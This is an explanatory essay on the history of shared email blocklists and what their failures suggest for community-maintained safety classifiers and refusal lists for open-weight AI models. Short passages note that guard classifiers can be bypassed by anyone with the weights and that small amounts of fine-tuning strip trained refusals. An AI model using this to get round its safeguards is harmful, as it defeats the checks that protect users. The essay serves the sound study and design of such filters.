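# Lessons from shared spam and harassment blocklists for community-maintained AI safety filters

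## How shared blocklists and AI safety filters work

A shared blocklist is a list of senders, accounts, sites or words that one person or group maintains and many others use to reject or hide material automatically. The practice took hold in email in 1997, when two software engineers began circulating a list of internet addresses that had sent them spam. Users of social networks later built similar lists against harassment. An AI safety filter does a similar job for a model that produces text or images by separating the requests or answers to allow from those to block.

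Volunteers and small organisations have started to maintain such filters for open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers cannot monitor or control how these models are used after release, so the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model for users, chooses the filters. Deployers can write their own, but it is easier to use a filter that somebody else maintains, just as mail administrators used other people's lists of spammers. People have relied on shared blocklists for almost thirty years, sometimes with bad results. It is not obvious how much of their experience applies to filters that are trained models.

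### Operator, subscriber and listed party

Every shared blocklist has an operator, who decides what goes on it; subscribers, who apply it to their own mail, feed or server; and listed parties, the people, servers or sites on it. Subscribers choose their operator, but listed parties do not, and they may not know that the list exists.

A blocklist operator publishes a list, which affects mail only if mail administrators use it. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) treats a listing as the operator's published opinion and leaves responsibility for acting on it with the administrator who chose to consult the list. This describes the mechanics fairly, but it is awkward for a listed party with a complaint, because the operator can reply that it only publishes the list and the administrator can reply that someone else made the entry.

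### One query, step by step

An email blocklist is usually a DNSBL, which its operator publishes through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to turn names into numeric addresses. Mail servers already use DNS routinely, so checking a sender takes one extra lookup. In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues found mail servers for more than 300,000 domains making such checks.

Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, set out the procedure with invented addresses. Suppose a server at 192.0.2.99 connects to deliver a message, and the receiving server subscribes to a list at bad.example.com. The receiving server reverses the four numbers of the sender's address, because DNS names run from the specific to the general and numeric addresses run the other way. Then it adds the list's domain, which gives

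`99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`

and looks that name up. If a record comes back, the sender is on the list. The record conventionally holds the value 127.0.0.2, which works as a code and not as a real destination; some lists use several codes, to tell a spam source from a machine with a malware infection, for instance. If DNS has no such name, the sender is not on the list. The operator can also attach a line of text giving the reason for the entry, and the receiving server often copies that text into the error message it returns. This bounce message may be the first a listed party hears of the matter.

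All of this happens before the receiving server accepts the body of the message, so the result depends only on who is sending. If a hundred customers share a mail server with one spammer, an entry for that server blocks mail from all of them, which is known as collateral damage. The lookup is exact, though, so anyone can repeat it and get the same answer. When the operator deletes an entry, the block ends once subscribers' stored copies of the old answer expire.

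### Where a filter attaches to a model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards for open-weight models into five stages, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Filters work at three points in this sequence: in the training data, in the model's trained behaviour, and in a separate program between the model and its users.

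Before training, a developer can delete documents on dangerous subjects. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) ranked this among the most durable defences available, because no downstream user can reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) supports this ranking. Its data filter included a keyword blocklist, and the filtered models resisted tampering more than ten times as well as models with the best protections added after training. However, a deployer can restore the missing information by connecting the model to a search tool. Any document that the filter removed by mistake is also missing from every copy of the model.

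To create trained refusals, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests it should decline. The resulting behavior is spread across the model's parameters. No file records what the model refuses, so nobody can look up or delete an individual entry. Removing the behavior as a whole is much easier. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples removed it, and in which even ordinary, harmless training data weakened it by accident.

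The remaining option is a safety classifier, or guard model, which is a separate model that labels text or images as allowed or not under a set of rules. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, distinguishes input classifiers, which check a request before it reaches the model, from output classifiers, which check the answer before it reaches the user. Tse and colleagues concede that anyone who has the weights can trivially bypass such a classifier, but they still value it for preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated users. Of the three arrangements, this one is the most like a DNSBL, because an outsider can maintain it and the deployer can replace it without changing the model. Developers also run similar classifiers over training data, so one classifier's mistakes can affect both what a model learns and which requests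 and answers are blocked.

Some filters include a refusal list, which is an explicit list of words, topics or sample requests that a model or its filter should decline. The chip company NVIDIA released its open-weight Cosmos video models with a fixed list of words alongside two classifiers. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a design in which one listed word is enough to reject a whole prompt. Like a DNSBL, such a list is easy to read but doesn't take context into account.

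Policy text consists of written rules that some safety classifiers, among them OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read each time they judge a piece of content. An operator can change the filter by editing these rules, with no retraining, but such edits fail more often than removing an entry from a DNSBL does. *LPG* (2026) tested content that broke a rule by deleting only that rule from the policy text and checking whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should have. With Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, the verdict changed in 64% of cases, rising to 82% when the model reasoned at length first. With DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, it changed in 36%.

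### Four recurring problems

A false positive is an entry or flag that does not meet the published criteria, or that most subscribers would not support. In email it means lost mail, and in an AI system it means a false refusal, in which the model or its filter declines a harmless request.

An appeal is a request by an affected person to review a listing or a filter's decision. The owner of a listed server can ask for a specific entry to be removed, but a user whom a classifier has refused has no such entry to dispute. Even a successful appeal may not help that user, because fixes to open-weight models work only where downstream developers choose to adopt them, as Tse and colleagues note.

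Capture happens when a list or filter comes to serve someone's interest, grudge or attack instead of its stated purpose. Lewis and Sergeant knew of operators who listed people for insulting them. Outsiders can also capture a list. Li and colleagues got their own harmless test servers onto the lists of 14 providers by sending mail to the hidden systems those providers use to catch spammers.

Subscribers to a shared blocklist trust its operator with part of the running of their servers, and Levine warned that a list's management can later change. A hosted AI filter can change even faster. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), which tested a commercial text-safety service, found that new releases appeared almost daily.

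### Wrong by what standard

Counting false positives requires a definition of a correct entry. For email lists, Lewis and Sergeant used the operator's own published criteria. A list that claims to cover only open relays (mail servers that forward messages for anybody) must contain nothing else. By the same reasoning, they accepted "spite listings", which are entries motivated by a grudge, if the operator disclosed the practice. Most subscribers would presumably find it absurd to call such entries correct, which is a reason to consider the subscribers' view as well.

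Classifiers are usually judged against a policy and a set of labels, and both can change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, includes cases in which the correct decision for the same image flips because the policy has changed. Labels are unreliable even under a fixed policy. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed prompts labelled harmless that its classifier had flagged, found that a notable portion deserved the flag, and concluded that the true false-positive rate was lower than the measured one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a similar review, in which 77% of its classifier's apparent misses were labelling errors but its excess flags were overwhelmingly real mistakes. Both teams were reviewing test results for their own product, so the corrected scores deserve some suspicion.

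Another approach is to decide labels by vote. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, built a Polish safety classifier from more than 60,000 ratings by over 1,500 volunteers. To score it, they counted a text as hateful, for example, when at least 60% of its raters had said it was. Lowering that threshold to 50% would turn some false positives into correct flags without changing the classifier.

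### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with the standard settled, most of a filter's flags can be wrong when its error rates are fairly low. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It makes 900 correct flags (90% of 1,000) and 1,980 wrong ones (2% of 99,000), so only about 31% of its flags are right. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one.

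In general, if a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and the filter flags a share $r$ of harmful requests and a share $f$ of harmless ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Keeping $r$ at 90% and $f$ at 2%, the result depends heavily on $p$:

| Harmful share of 100,000 requests | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
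| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

To get even half its flags right at 1%, this filter would have to bring its false-positive rate down from 2% to about 0.9%.

Developers often report results from the top row, because test sets tend to hold roughly equal amounts of harmful and harmless material. Tuzhykov tested a detector for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access) on a balanced set of English text, and 95.7% of its flags were correct. It caught 92.5% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. With those rates and 1% harmful traffic, the formula gives a share of correct flags of about 18%; Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound is 8.3%. Some test sets are even less like ordinary use. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) used a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the texts concern crime.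 When they tuned their classifier's thresholds on it, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

Real traffic looks more like the third row. Wróbel and colleagues ran several classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users and had people check whether each flag was correct under that classifier's own rules. The share of correct flags ranged from 7.8% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 to 77.7% for their own model. An older Polish classifier scored 31.6%, almost exactly the figure in the worked example. Multiplying each classifier's flag rate by its share of correct flags shows that the harmful prompts it caught made up between 1.4% and 2.5% of all prompts. The true share of harmful prompts is probably somewhat higher, since nobody checked the prompts that no classifier had flagged, but an assumption of 1% is plausible.

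### Rejecting on a flag, or scoring it

The harm done by wrong flags depends on how the subscriber uses them. Levine described two practices among mail administrators. In the simpler one, the server checks its lists in turn and refuses the connection at the first hit. In the other, each hit adds weight to the message's score, and the server rejects the message only when the score passes a threshold.

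Suppose a second filter with the same error rates is added to the worked example, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. If either flag is enough to reject a request, the pair rejects 990 harmful requests and about 3,920 harmless ones, so the share of rejections that are correct drops to 20%. If both flags are required, the pair rejects 810 harmful requests and about 40 harmless ones. That makes 95% of rejections correct, but the pair misses 190 harmful requests, compared with 100 for a single filter.

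Before any flag, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 99. The filter flags 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, so one flag multiplies those odds by 45. At 45 to 99, the request is still more likely to be harmless. A second independent flag multiplies the odds by 45 again, to about 20 to 1. Adding weights to get a score is equivalent if the weights are the logarithms of those multipliers. But independence is a generous assumption. Two lists that copy from each other, or two classifiers trained on the same data, tend to make the same mistakes, so the second flag adds little evidence.

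A score also allows responses milder than rejection. Wróbel and colleagues' classifier returns a score for each category and lets the deployer set the threshold. They suggest answering signs of self-harm with a helpline number instead of a block. The guard in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, uses a dictionary filter to block banned expressions outright, while a flag from one of its classifiers can prompt the model to revise its answer or refuse.

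Scoring makes appeals harder. A server that rejects at the first hit can name the list responsible, so the sender knows whom to contact. When a rejection is based on several weak signals, no single entry explains it. Li and colleagues found bounce messages that told senders only that they were on "many" lists.

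## The first spam blocklists: MAPS and ORBS, 1997 to 2001

Paul Vixie and Dave Rand, the engineers behind the 1997 list, ran it through an organisation called the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). The list began when Vixie blocked one company, Cyber Promotions, on his own systems. The company sent bulk mail through servers it had set up to be hard to block. Other network operators followed his lead, according to the Berkman Center's *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, the notes of a 1999 Harvard class at which he spoke. In *Information re*, Vixie (1997) counted 22 networks taking the list that June and 15 more waiting for him to connect them. He felt unable to hire help because, by some measures, paying someone to support the list would be conspiracy.

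MAPS first distributed its Realtime Blackhole List (RBL) as a feed to routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. A router using the feed discarded everything bound for a listed address, including requests for web pages. In *BGP blackholing spam*, Bush (1997) encouraged other operators to take the feed but expected that keeping the list up to date would be more work than running the feed. MAPS later also published the RBL as a DNSBL, which mail servers could use to reject mail without blocking other traffic. By July 2000 the RBL had more than 3,000 entries and 20,000 subscribers, including internet providers, corporations and government agencies, according to Chief Marketer's *Yesmail Gets Restraining Order Against MAPS Blacklist*.

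### Getting on and off the list

MAPS worked from nominations. Its most detailed instructions for nominators, *Guidelines for reporting email abuse*, date from 2004, and practice in the 1990s was probably looser. The guidelines required a nominator to complain first to the provider whose customer had sent the spam or whose server had carried it, enclosing the whole message with its headers. If that failed, the nominator notified the owner of the address and the network above it, explaining what was about to happen, why, and how to avoid it, and then telephoned if necessary. The nomination had to include the spam, the complaint, any replies and notes of any calls, in enough detail for an uninvolved person to follow the case. MAPS told nominators to wait while a provider was willing to fix the problem, and to nominate the smallest range of addresses that would stop the spam.

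Vixie (1998), in *RBL Update*, wrote that volunteers did the research but that he made each decision, because he was the one who got sued. By late 1999 MAPS had five volunteers and three full-time staff, who added about 80 entries a week and removed about half as many. Any board member could remove an entry, even if another member disagreed, so a listed party had to persuade only one of them. This gave some protection against a grudge.

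A listed party still had to reach somebody to appeal. In November 1998 Alan Bechtold, who ran a web-hosting company, complained in a letter that a MAPS volunteer had hung up on him and that his email to Vixie had bounced because Vixie's mail server used the list. *Best Practices for Being Permanently Added to the RBL* (Black, 1998), a parody guide to staying listed for life, reprinted the letter. Bechtold's account is one-sided, and on his lawyers' advice he had refused to drop two customers who had advertised their sites with spam. But whoever was right about the entry, an operator shouldn't receive appeals through the same filter that blocks the people appealing.

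Anyone could look up a single address and read why MAPS had listed it. To see the whole list, a person had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which Vixie explained as a precaution against libel claims. As a result, outsiders could not estimate what share of the entries were false positives.

### Collateral damage as pressure

In June 1998 MAPS listed mail servers at MSN, Microsoft's internet service, because spammers were relaying mail through them. By Vixie's account, Microsoft first moved the servers to new addresses. Its customers called to ask why their mail was bouncing, and support staff told at least one of them that only the recipient's provider could lift the block. After three and a half days, with complaints from MSN customers still arriving at about two a minute, Microsoft promised to stop relaying mail for outsiders, and MAPS removed the entry based on that promise.

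Vixie had worried about listing a provider of that size, but there is a serious argument for doing it. A provider that keeps a spammer as a customer collects a fee, while the spam goes to people elsewhere who have no influence over the provider. Blocking only the spammer's address achieves little if the provider can assign a new one. Blocking the provider's other paying customers gives them a reason to complain, and if the provider then closes its relays, spam through those servers stops for everyone, including people who never subscribed to the list. That might justify a few days of lost mail. However, as a former MAPS worker acknowledged in Spam Resource's *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL* (2001), a listed party has less reason to reform when the list has fewer subscribers.

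The law professor David Post thought such pressure was legitimate as well as useful. His *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000) described the RBL as a group boycott that providers were free to join or leave. He was answering Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, whose *The Spam Wars* (The Industry Standard, 1998) argued that vigilantes should not settle basic questions about how the internet works. At the Harvard class, Post added that a law against spam would have to define spam and would have the force of the state behind it, whereas MAPS could only shun people.

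The customers had done nothing wrong. One network operator objected to Vixie in the same thread, *RBL Update*, that spam did almost no harm compared with losing email contact during a trip, and asked MAPS to announce any such block in advance so that people could tell it not to go ahead. The operator was probably underrating the harm from spam, which was spread thinly over many people, but was right that the block hurt a few people badly. MAPS intended this harm, because it needed the bystanders to suffer enough to complain.

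In June 2000, MAPS listed a block of 256 addresses belonging to Media3, a web-hosting company in Massachusetts. MAPS objected that Media3 would not stop its customers from advertising their websites with spam, and that some of those sites sold software for sending bulk mail. In November it added five more blocks, for a total of about 1,500 addresses. Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware* reported that the blocked sites included those of the town of Cary, North Carolina, two romance novelists, and Peacefire, a group that campaigned against internet filters. MAPS did not allege that any of these addresses had sent spam. Media3 had also followed MAPS's advice to give every site its own address, which allowed MAPS to block one site without the others, but MAPS still blocked the others.

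Most subscribers used the list only for mail, so they could still reach Peacefire's website. The blocked websites were unreachable only for people whose traffic crossed a network using the router feed, such as AboveNet, a large carrier whose chief technology officer had co-founded MAPS. Those people saw a failed connection with no explanation, and Peacefire learned of the block from them. Customers who do not know why they are cut off will not press their provider about spam.

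They also need other providers to choose from. MIT's network manager pointed out at the Harvard class that anyone who wanted broadband in Cambridge had to buy it from one company and accept whatever list that company used. Post replied that most people could choose among many providers, but conceded that his analysis might change if one or two firms served the whole country.

Vixie acknowledged that blocking harmed people who were not sending spam. In a 1997 interview that Slashdot quoted, he called the blocking of spammers' web hosts "censorship of something that isn't spam". Two years later he described parents who could not email their children at college as part of a necessary evil. The pressure worked on Microsoft, which only had to change a setting. Media3 disagreed with MAPS about a web host's obligations to strangers. The block on Media3 lasted more than a year and ended in a settlement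 whose terms neither side published.

### ORBS and automatic testing

Alan Brown ran the Open Relay Behaviour-modification System (ORBS) in New Zealand. It tested mail servers automatically to find open relays, so it did not rely on an argument about what a provider owed to others. In such a test, software connects to a server as a stranger and asks it to forward a message to an outside address. If the message arrives, the relay is open. Vixie, a competitor, told the Harvard class that ORBS then listed the server without notice or human involvement.

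A relay test is objective, unlike a judgement about "spam support", because the server's owner can repeat it. But an open relay is not necessarily a source of spam. MIT had so many computers that its network manager could not keep all of them closed to relaying, and ORBS moved the university to a separate list that was harder to get off. A small company with the same fault would have had to wait, but some companies exempted MIT from the ORBS list because it was MIT, and some subscribers dropped ORBS altogether when they discovered that it blocked the university. The class notes call this "Justice for the Mighty".

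MAPS also tested relays, but MIT's manager considered its test less thorough and thought it sent too few messages to be reliable. MAPS had listed MIT too, and the two disagreed about how much warning MAPS had given. Vixie defended MAPS by saying that people there had been able to make an intelligent exception for the university, which ORBS could not do.

MAPS also ran a list that fell between the two designs, the Relay Spam Stopper. Al Iverson had created it before MAPS took it on, as Vixie (2001) recalled in *Stealth Blocking*. Under the 2004 rules, an entry required proof that a relay was open and that spam had passed through it. McCullagh (2001), in *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*, judged this semi-automated list far more effective against spam than the RBL, partly because MAPS updated it faster. Blocklists therefore had an option besides slow manual review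 and careless automation, which was to let a program do the testing but require evidence of actual abuse.

Many administrators considered the testing itself abusive. ORBS used their servers without permission, to carry a message they had not asked for, and a spammer looking for relays to exploit would do much the same thing. Brown's defenders could answer that spammers were going to find those relays anyway. AboveNet, which supplied ORBS's own internet provider, cut ORBS off. Vixie later called this a simple response to forced scans of AboveNet's other customers, which broke its rules on acceptable use. He also admitted that the affair became so big because two AboveNet executives were owners of MAPS. The breach may well have been real, but a rival's owners were badly placed to punish it. (The 2012 code of practice by Lewis and Sergeant permits scanning so long as it is not destructive.)

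### The lawsuits against MAPS

Bechtold had threatened in 1998 to sue MAPS and every one of its subscribers. Vixie had expected a suit much earlier, and rather hoped for one, because he thought that a court might settle what Congress would not. When the suits came, they came together:

| Company | Business | Sued | First ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesmail | Email marketing | July 2000 | Order against listing granted | Agreed in August 2000 to use only verified mailing lists |
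| Harris Interactive | Online polling | Around the end of July 2000 | Order for removal refused | Dropped the suit in September 2000; MAPS removed it in August 2001 |
| Black Ice | Software | October 2000 | None by August 2001 | Still in court in August 2001 |
| Exactis | Bulk email delivery | November 2000 | Order for removal granted | MAPS had to remove about 150 servers |
| Media3 | Web hosting | December 2000 | Order for removal refused | Settled in August 2001; MAPS removed it |

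The marketers mostly disagreed with MAPS about what permission means. MAPS wanted confirmed opt-in, in which a company writes to each new address and adds it to a mailing list only if the owner replies. According to Chief Marketer's *Cease Fire*, Vixie considered anything less too easy to abuse, since anyone can type in another person's address. Many marketers thought one sign-up was enough. A blocklist entry for a company that required only one sign-up could therefore be correct by MAPS's criteria, even if many of the company's subscribers considered it a false positive.

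The Exactis case depended partly on how many complaints MAPS had received. InternetNews' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* (2000) reported a MAPS official's testimony that fewer than a dozen complaints had named Exactis in 2000, when it sent more than four billion emails. That is less than one complaint for every 330 million messages. Few people who receive spam ever write to a blocklist, so the true rate of unwanted mail must have been far higher, but so few complaints are weak evidence for blocking 150 servers. MAPS instead justified the block by saying that Exactis had broken an agreement to verify its lists. Exactis said that MAPS had listed it without warning during constructive talks.

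MAPS had always maintained that subscribers made their own decision to block mail. Harris accepted that claim and did better by suing the subscribers. Its complaint named Microsoft, America Online and ten other internet providers, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft, Harris Interactive Reach Anti-Spam Settlement* (2000). Schonwald's *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case* (2000) reported that the judge refused to order Harris's removal from the RBL, but the ruling soon made little difference. Once America Online and Microsoft, the two subscribers whose decisions mattered most, let its mail through, Harris could reach 98.3% of the 6.6 million people on its panel, a company executive said in InternetNews' *Jabs Traded, Slugfest Ends*. Harris then dropped the case. MAPS kept Harris on the list for almost another year, until the company promised to use confirmed opt-in.

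Media3 lost its first hearing. The judge found that it had not shown irreparable injury, according to InternetNews' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001), and wrote that the label "spam-friendly" appeared accurate, which made a defamation claim doubtful. This was the closest MAPS came to the court approval it wanted. Each side had won two early orders before the settlements, and the law was about as unclear in August 2001 as before.

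By then MAPS had also stopped giving the RBL away. As the former worker writing in Spam Resource understood it, subscribers now had to pay, or at least sign a contract, because so many organisations were using the list for free that they strained its resources. He sympathised, but expected charging to shrink the list's audience and so reduce the pressure on listed parties. Vixie wrote in *what the heck do i do now?* that the RBL later passed to a company called Kelkea and then to the security firm Trend Micro.

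### The end of ORBS

Brown had no staff or legal team. ORBS was not fully automatic, since entries could also be added by hand for reasons unrelated to open relays, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Court order gets Xtra, Actrix off spam list*. In 2001 two internet providers, Xtra and Actrix, and the accounting firm KPMG obtained a High Court injunction requiring Brown to remove them from the list. Brown missed the next hearing and said that the court would issue a warrant for his arrest unless he complied in full. An Xtra manager told Michael Foreman of the New Zealand Herald that such warrants were a standard way of getting defendants to attend, and denied trying to close ORBS down.

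*Status of relays.orbs.org* (2007), a history of the affair, reports that the courts found the Xtra and Actrix entries to be false. ORBS had described an Actrix server as the input side of an open relay, which Actrix denied. An Actrix representative blamed the entry on a quarrel between Brown and Domainz, which ran New Zealand's domain registry. If the representative was right, Brown, who ran ORBS, used the list in his own quarrel, and subscribers who thought they were acting on test results were taking his side.

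ORBS closed the month after the injunction, which had only required it to remove particular companies. By 4 June 2001, network operators were asking each other whether a court had shut it down, in a thread that includes *ORBS go bye bye?* (Griffin, 2001). Brown told Adam Gifford of the New Zealand Herald that ORBS closed because his internet company, Manawatu Internet Services, which had paid for everything, had collapsed and somebody had bought the server ORBS ran on.

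Legal costs had contributed to the company's failure, however. A defamation suit by Patrick O'Brien, the former head of Domainz, and two other court cases had brought Brown close to bankruptcy, according to The Register's *Ex-ORBS owner loses defamation suit* (2001). In *O'Brien v Brown*, Judge Ross (2001) ruled against him on 31 August, after ORBS had closed, and ordered him to pay NZ$42,000. The suit was over what Brown had written about O'Brien on a mailing list and an online bulletin, not over an ORBS entry. Brown, who had represented himself, said that he was worth about $500. Hundreds of organisations that had used ORBS to reject mail lost it partly because its operator could not afford his legal costs.

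## Anonymous operators, removal fees and sudden shutdowns, and the 2012 code of practice

Companies could sue MAPS and ORBS because they knew who ran those lists, but the operators of SPEWS, the Spam Prevention Early Warning System, never gave their names. When a provider kept a spammer as a customer, the operators extended the listing from the spammer's address to neighbouring addresses, and sometimes to the provider's whole network.

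In December 2002 a member of a mailing list for North American network operators asked why anyone would list a block of 8,192 addresses because one of them hosted a website advertised in spam. Another member blamed SPEWS and its lack of accountability. Fidelman (2002) had run into the same problem and described in *Spam. Again* how such entries spread. The popular blocklist relays.osirusoft.com combined data from several dozen sources, including SPEWS, so an administrator who used it could be enforcing SPEWS's decisions without ever having chosen SPEWS.

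MAPS had put similar pressure on providers, but MSN could get off the RBL by promising to close its relays. A provider listed on SPEWS had no way to contact the operators to make such a promise. The operators had some reason to hide, given what lawsuits had done to Alan Brown, but they could have answered email without giving their names.

An anonymous imitator called APEWS appeared in January 2007. It refused removal requests by email, fax, voicemail or letter and sent people to public newsgroups, where strangers with no power over the list answered them, often rudely. By August it listed about 1.8 billion addresses, or 42% of all possible addresses under the internet's original numbering system. In a test that year on one administrator's mail, APEWS caught 73% of spam and 26% of the newsletters he had asked for. A made-up list covering an arbitrary 42% of addresses caught 63% of the spam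 and 31% of the newsletters, so most of APEWS's apparent success came from its size. APEWS depended on distributors who could not ignore complaints as it did, and most of its subscribers lost access that August when two other blocklists, UCEPROTECT and SORBS, stopped distributing its data.

### Paying to leave UCEPROTECT

UCEPROTECT, run from Germany, publishes three lists. Level 1 contains single addresses, Level 2 blocks of addresses, and Level 3 the entire address space of providers with many Level 1 entries. According to Palisade's *Email blocklist · UCEPROTECT-Network*, UCEPROTECT calls Level 3 a tool for hardliners and warns that it can harm innocent senders. A single sender cannot end a Level 3 entry, which lapses only when the provider's count of Level 1 entries falls far enough.

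In 2016 a network operator reported that UCEPROTECT's Level 3 list covered its whole network because about 0.2% of its addresses were on Level 1. To get off the list, the operator could pay roughly 500 euros or wait a week, provided none of its addresses hit a UCEPROTECT trap in the meantime. Tim (2016) replied in *listed in UCEProtect level 3 blacklist* that the network must already have been receiving plenty of abuse complaints. That may be true, but it doesn't help users of the other 99.8% of addresses, who never saw those complaints.

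Five years later, members of a mailing list run by RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, argued about whether the fees were legitimate. Worbs (2021), in *About whitelisting*, gave the prices as 89 Swiss francs for a Level 1 entry, 249 for Level 2 and 449 for Level 3. He argued that nobody who charges for removal can be neutral. A defender answered that entries expire without payment seven days after the problem stops. Vesely (2021), in *UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget*, replied that a whitelist, which cost senders 25 francs for a month or 90 for two years, had the same effect as paid removal.

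Free expiry makes the charge of extortion too strong, but a company whose mail is bouncing may be unable to wait a week, so it would be paying for speed. Fees also give an operator a financial reason to set loose criteria and list whole networks, since each wide entry creates more potential customers. Even an honest operator would find it hard to prove that this incentive had no influence.

RIPE NCC had been displaying UCEPROTECT's entries in a public lookup tool. Teuschel (2021), writing for RIPE NCC in the same thread, promised that a small group of experts would help vet the blocklists it might show. Worldstream, a hosting company, tells its customers in *Why we ignore UCEPROTECT listings* (2024) to do nothing, arguing that few mail systems rely on the list. Worldstream has an interest in saying so, but the evidence mostly supports the claim. Li and colleagues found UCEPROTECT in the bounce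 messages of only about 1% of the domains known to use blocklists.

### What mail servers did when Osirusoft closed

Joe Jared created the free blocklist relays.osirusoft.com in 2001, combining other people's blocklists with the results of his own open-relay tests. Jared testified that servers at one point checked between 12% and 20% of all email against the list, according to the California appeal judgment in *Pallorium, Inc. v. Jared* (O'Leary, 2007).

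In August 2003 attackers flooded Jared's servers with traffic. Herbert (2003), in *relays.osirusoft.com*, counted at least three blocklists under such attack that week and complained that some networks had been slow to help. Jared was away from home and could not fend off the attack. On 26 August he gave up and configured his blocklist to report every address on the internet as listed.

Jon Lewis (2003), a network administrator, worked out what Jared had apparently added to the list's DNS data. It was a wildcard, a single record that answers every query:

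`* 24H A 127.0.0.2`

An accompanying line of text asked people to stop using the list. The "24H" allowed other computers to store each answer for a day.

The effect on a subscriber depended first on whether its queries got through. Welty (2003) warned fellow network operators that the list was returning 127.0.0.2 for everything. A quarter of an hour later, Miller (2003) was seeing only timeouts. A mail server that received the answer and rejected on any hit refused all mail. One that added up scores would have raised every message's spam score slightly, possibly enough to cross the threshold. A server that got no answer would normally have let the message through after the query timed out.

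Many servers did refuse everything. Olson learned of the problem two days later, when people told him they couldn't email his server (*relays.Osirusoft.com down?*, 2003). Welty had noted in his own warning that nobody still using the list would receive it. Aarnio feared that the bounces would get many members of the Linux kernel mailing list unsubscribed (*osirusoft.com DNS BLs are broken*, 2003). A subscriber who thought Osirusoft one of the best lists available described considerable trouble with mail and even with comments on the blog (*R.I.P. Osirusoft*, 2003).

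Jared explained his decision on an OsiruSoft page that was still online in 2008. Queries for the list were overwhelming the network he ran his business on, and he argued that people would ignore the problem if he stopped answering. Jon Lewis thought that emptying the list or turning off its servers would have done much less harm. He was right about the harm, but an empty list would have kept attracting queries. Listing everything did not reliably stop them either. Almost five years after the shutdown, the page still carried a request that people whose mail had bounced contact the providers that used the list.

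### The quiet end of SORBS

SORBS, the Spam and Open Relay Blocking System, lasted much longer. Michelle Sullivan started it in Australia as a list of open relays, and it later passed to the company GFI and then to Proofpoint, a security firm. Proofpoint closed it on 5 June 2024. In *sorbs is gone*, Sullivan (2024) announced that the closure was "effective immediately(ish)" and that she was losing her job. She wrote that Proofpoint would empty the lists and then move the domain to dedicated "decommissioning" servers.

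When SORBS shut down, its lists went empty and so reported every sender as unlisted. Mail servers had no reason to reject everything this time, but subscribers who relied on SORBS received more spam and could easily miss the change. *Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net* (2024) counted 18 separate lists that administrators should remove from their settings, and noted that the SORBS website still gave no sign of the shutdown. HetrixTools (2024), which monitors blocklists for its customers, saw the lists go empty on 6 June and counted some addresses as delisted. It learned two days later that SORBS had shut down.

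SORBS had shown this on a smaller scale in July 2007, when Sullivan emptied two of its lists without posting a notice, an omission Sullivan later apologised for. In one tester's mail, the combined SORBS list had caught about 47% of spam before the change and caught between 14% and 19% after it. The share of newsletters it wrongly blocked fell from roughly 9% to zero.

The remaining worry in 2024 was the domain name, which heise online's *Blocked out* reported spammers were trying to acquire. A new owner of a dead blocklist's domain controls the answers sent to subscribers who forgot to stop using it, and can cause harm without intending to. In April 2019 a company that parks unused domain names took over the domain of another dead list, bad.psky.me. According to HetrixTools, the change made every address show up as listed.

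### The rules in RFC 6471

Lewis and Sergeant wrote their 2012 code of practice, RFC 6471, with failures like Osirusoft's in mind. (This is Chris Lewis, not the Jon Lewis who analysed Jared's wildcard.) The code records the consensus of a volunteer spam research group. It is advice, not a technical standard, and nobody enforces it on public DNSBLs, of which there were more than 700 when it appeared. It distinguishes what operators "must" do from what they "should" do.

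Lewis and Sergeant say that an operator should publish its criteria for adding and removing entries, and must then follow them. The criteria can be anything. They accept spite listings that are disclosed, so by the same logic they would allow SPEWS to list a spammer's neighbours. Operators do not have to give their names, but they must disclose how broad and how aggressive their entries are, so that subscribers can decide whether to reject mail that matches an entry or only count the match towards a score.

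An operator should also keep an audit trail recording why each entry exists, and preferably make it public. It may withhold details that would help spammers, such as the location of its spamtraps, which are hidden addresses used only to catch spammers. A public audit trail would have let outsiders check many MAPS entries without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

Entries should expire unless the reason for them persists. Lewis and Sergeant noticed that on some automatic lists the error rate rises with the time since the last detection. The right interval depends on the list. A fast automatic list can drop entries quickly, since it will soon catch any sender that resumes spamming, while an entry for a known bad actor's domain may last for years. Operators should periodically review manual entries.

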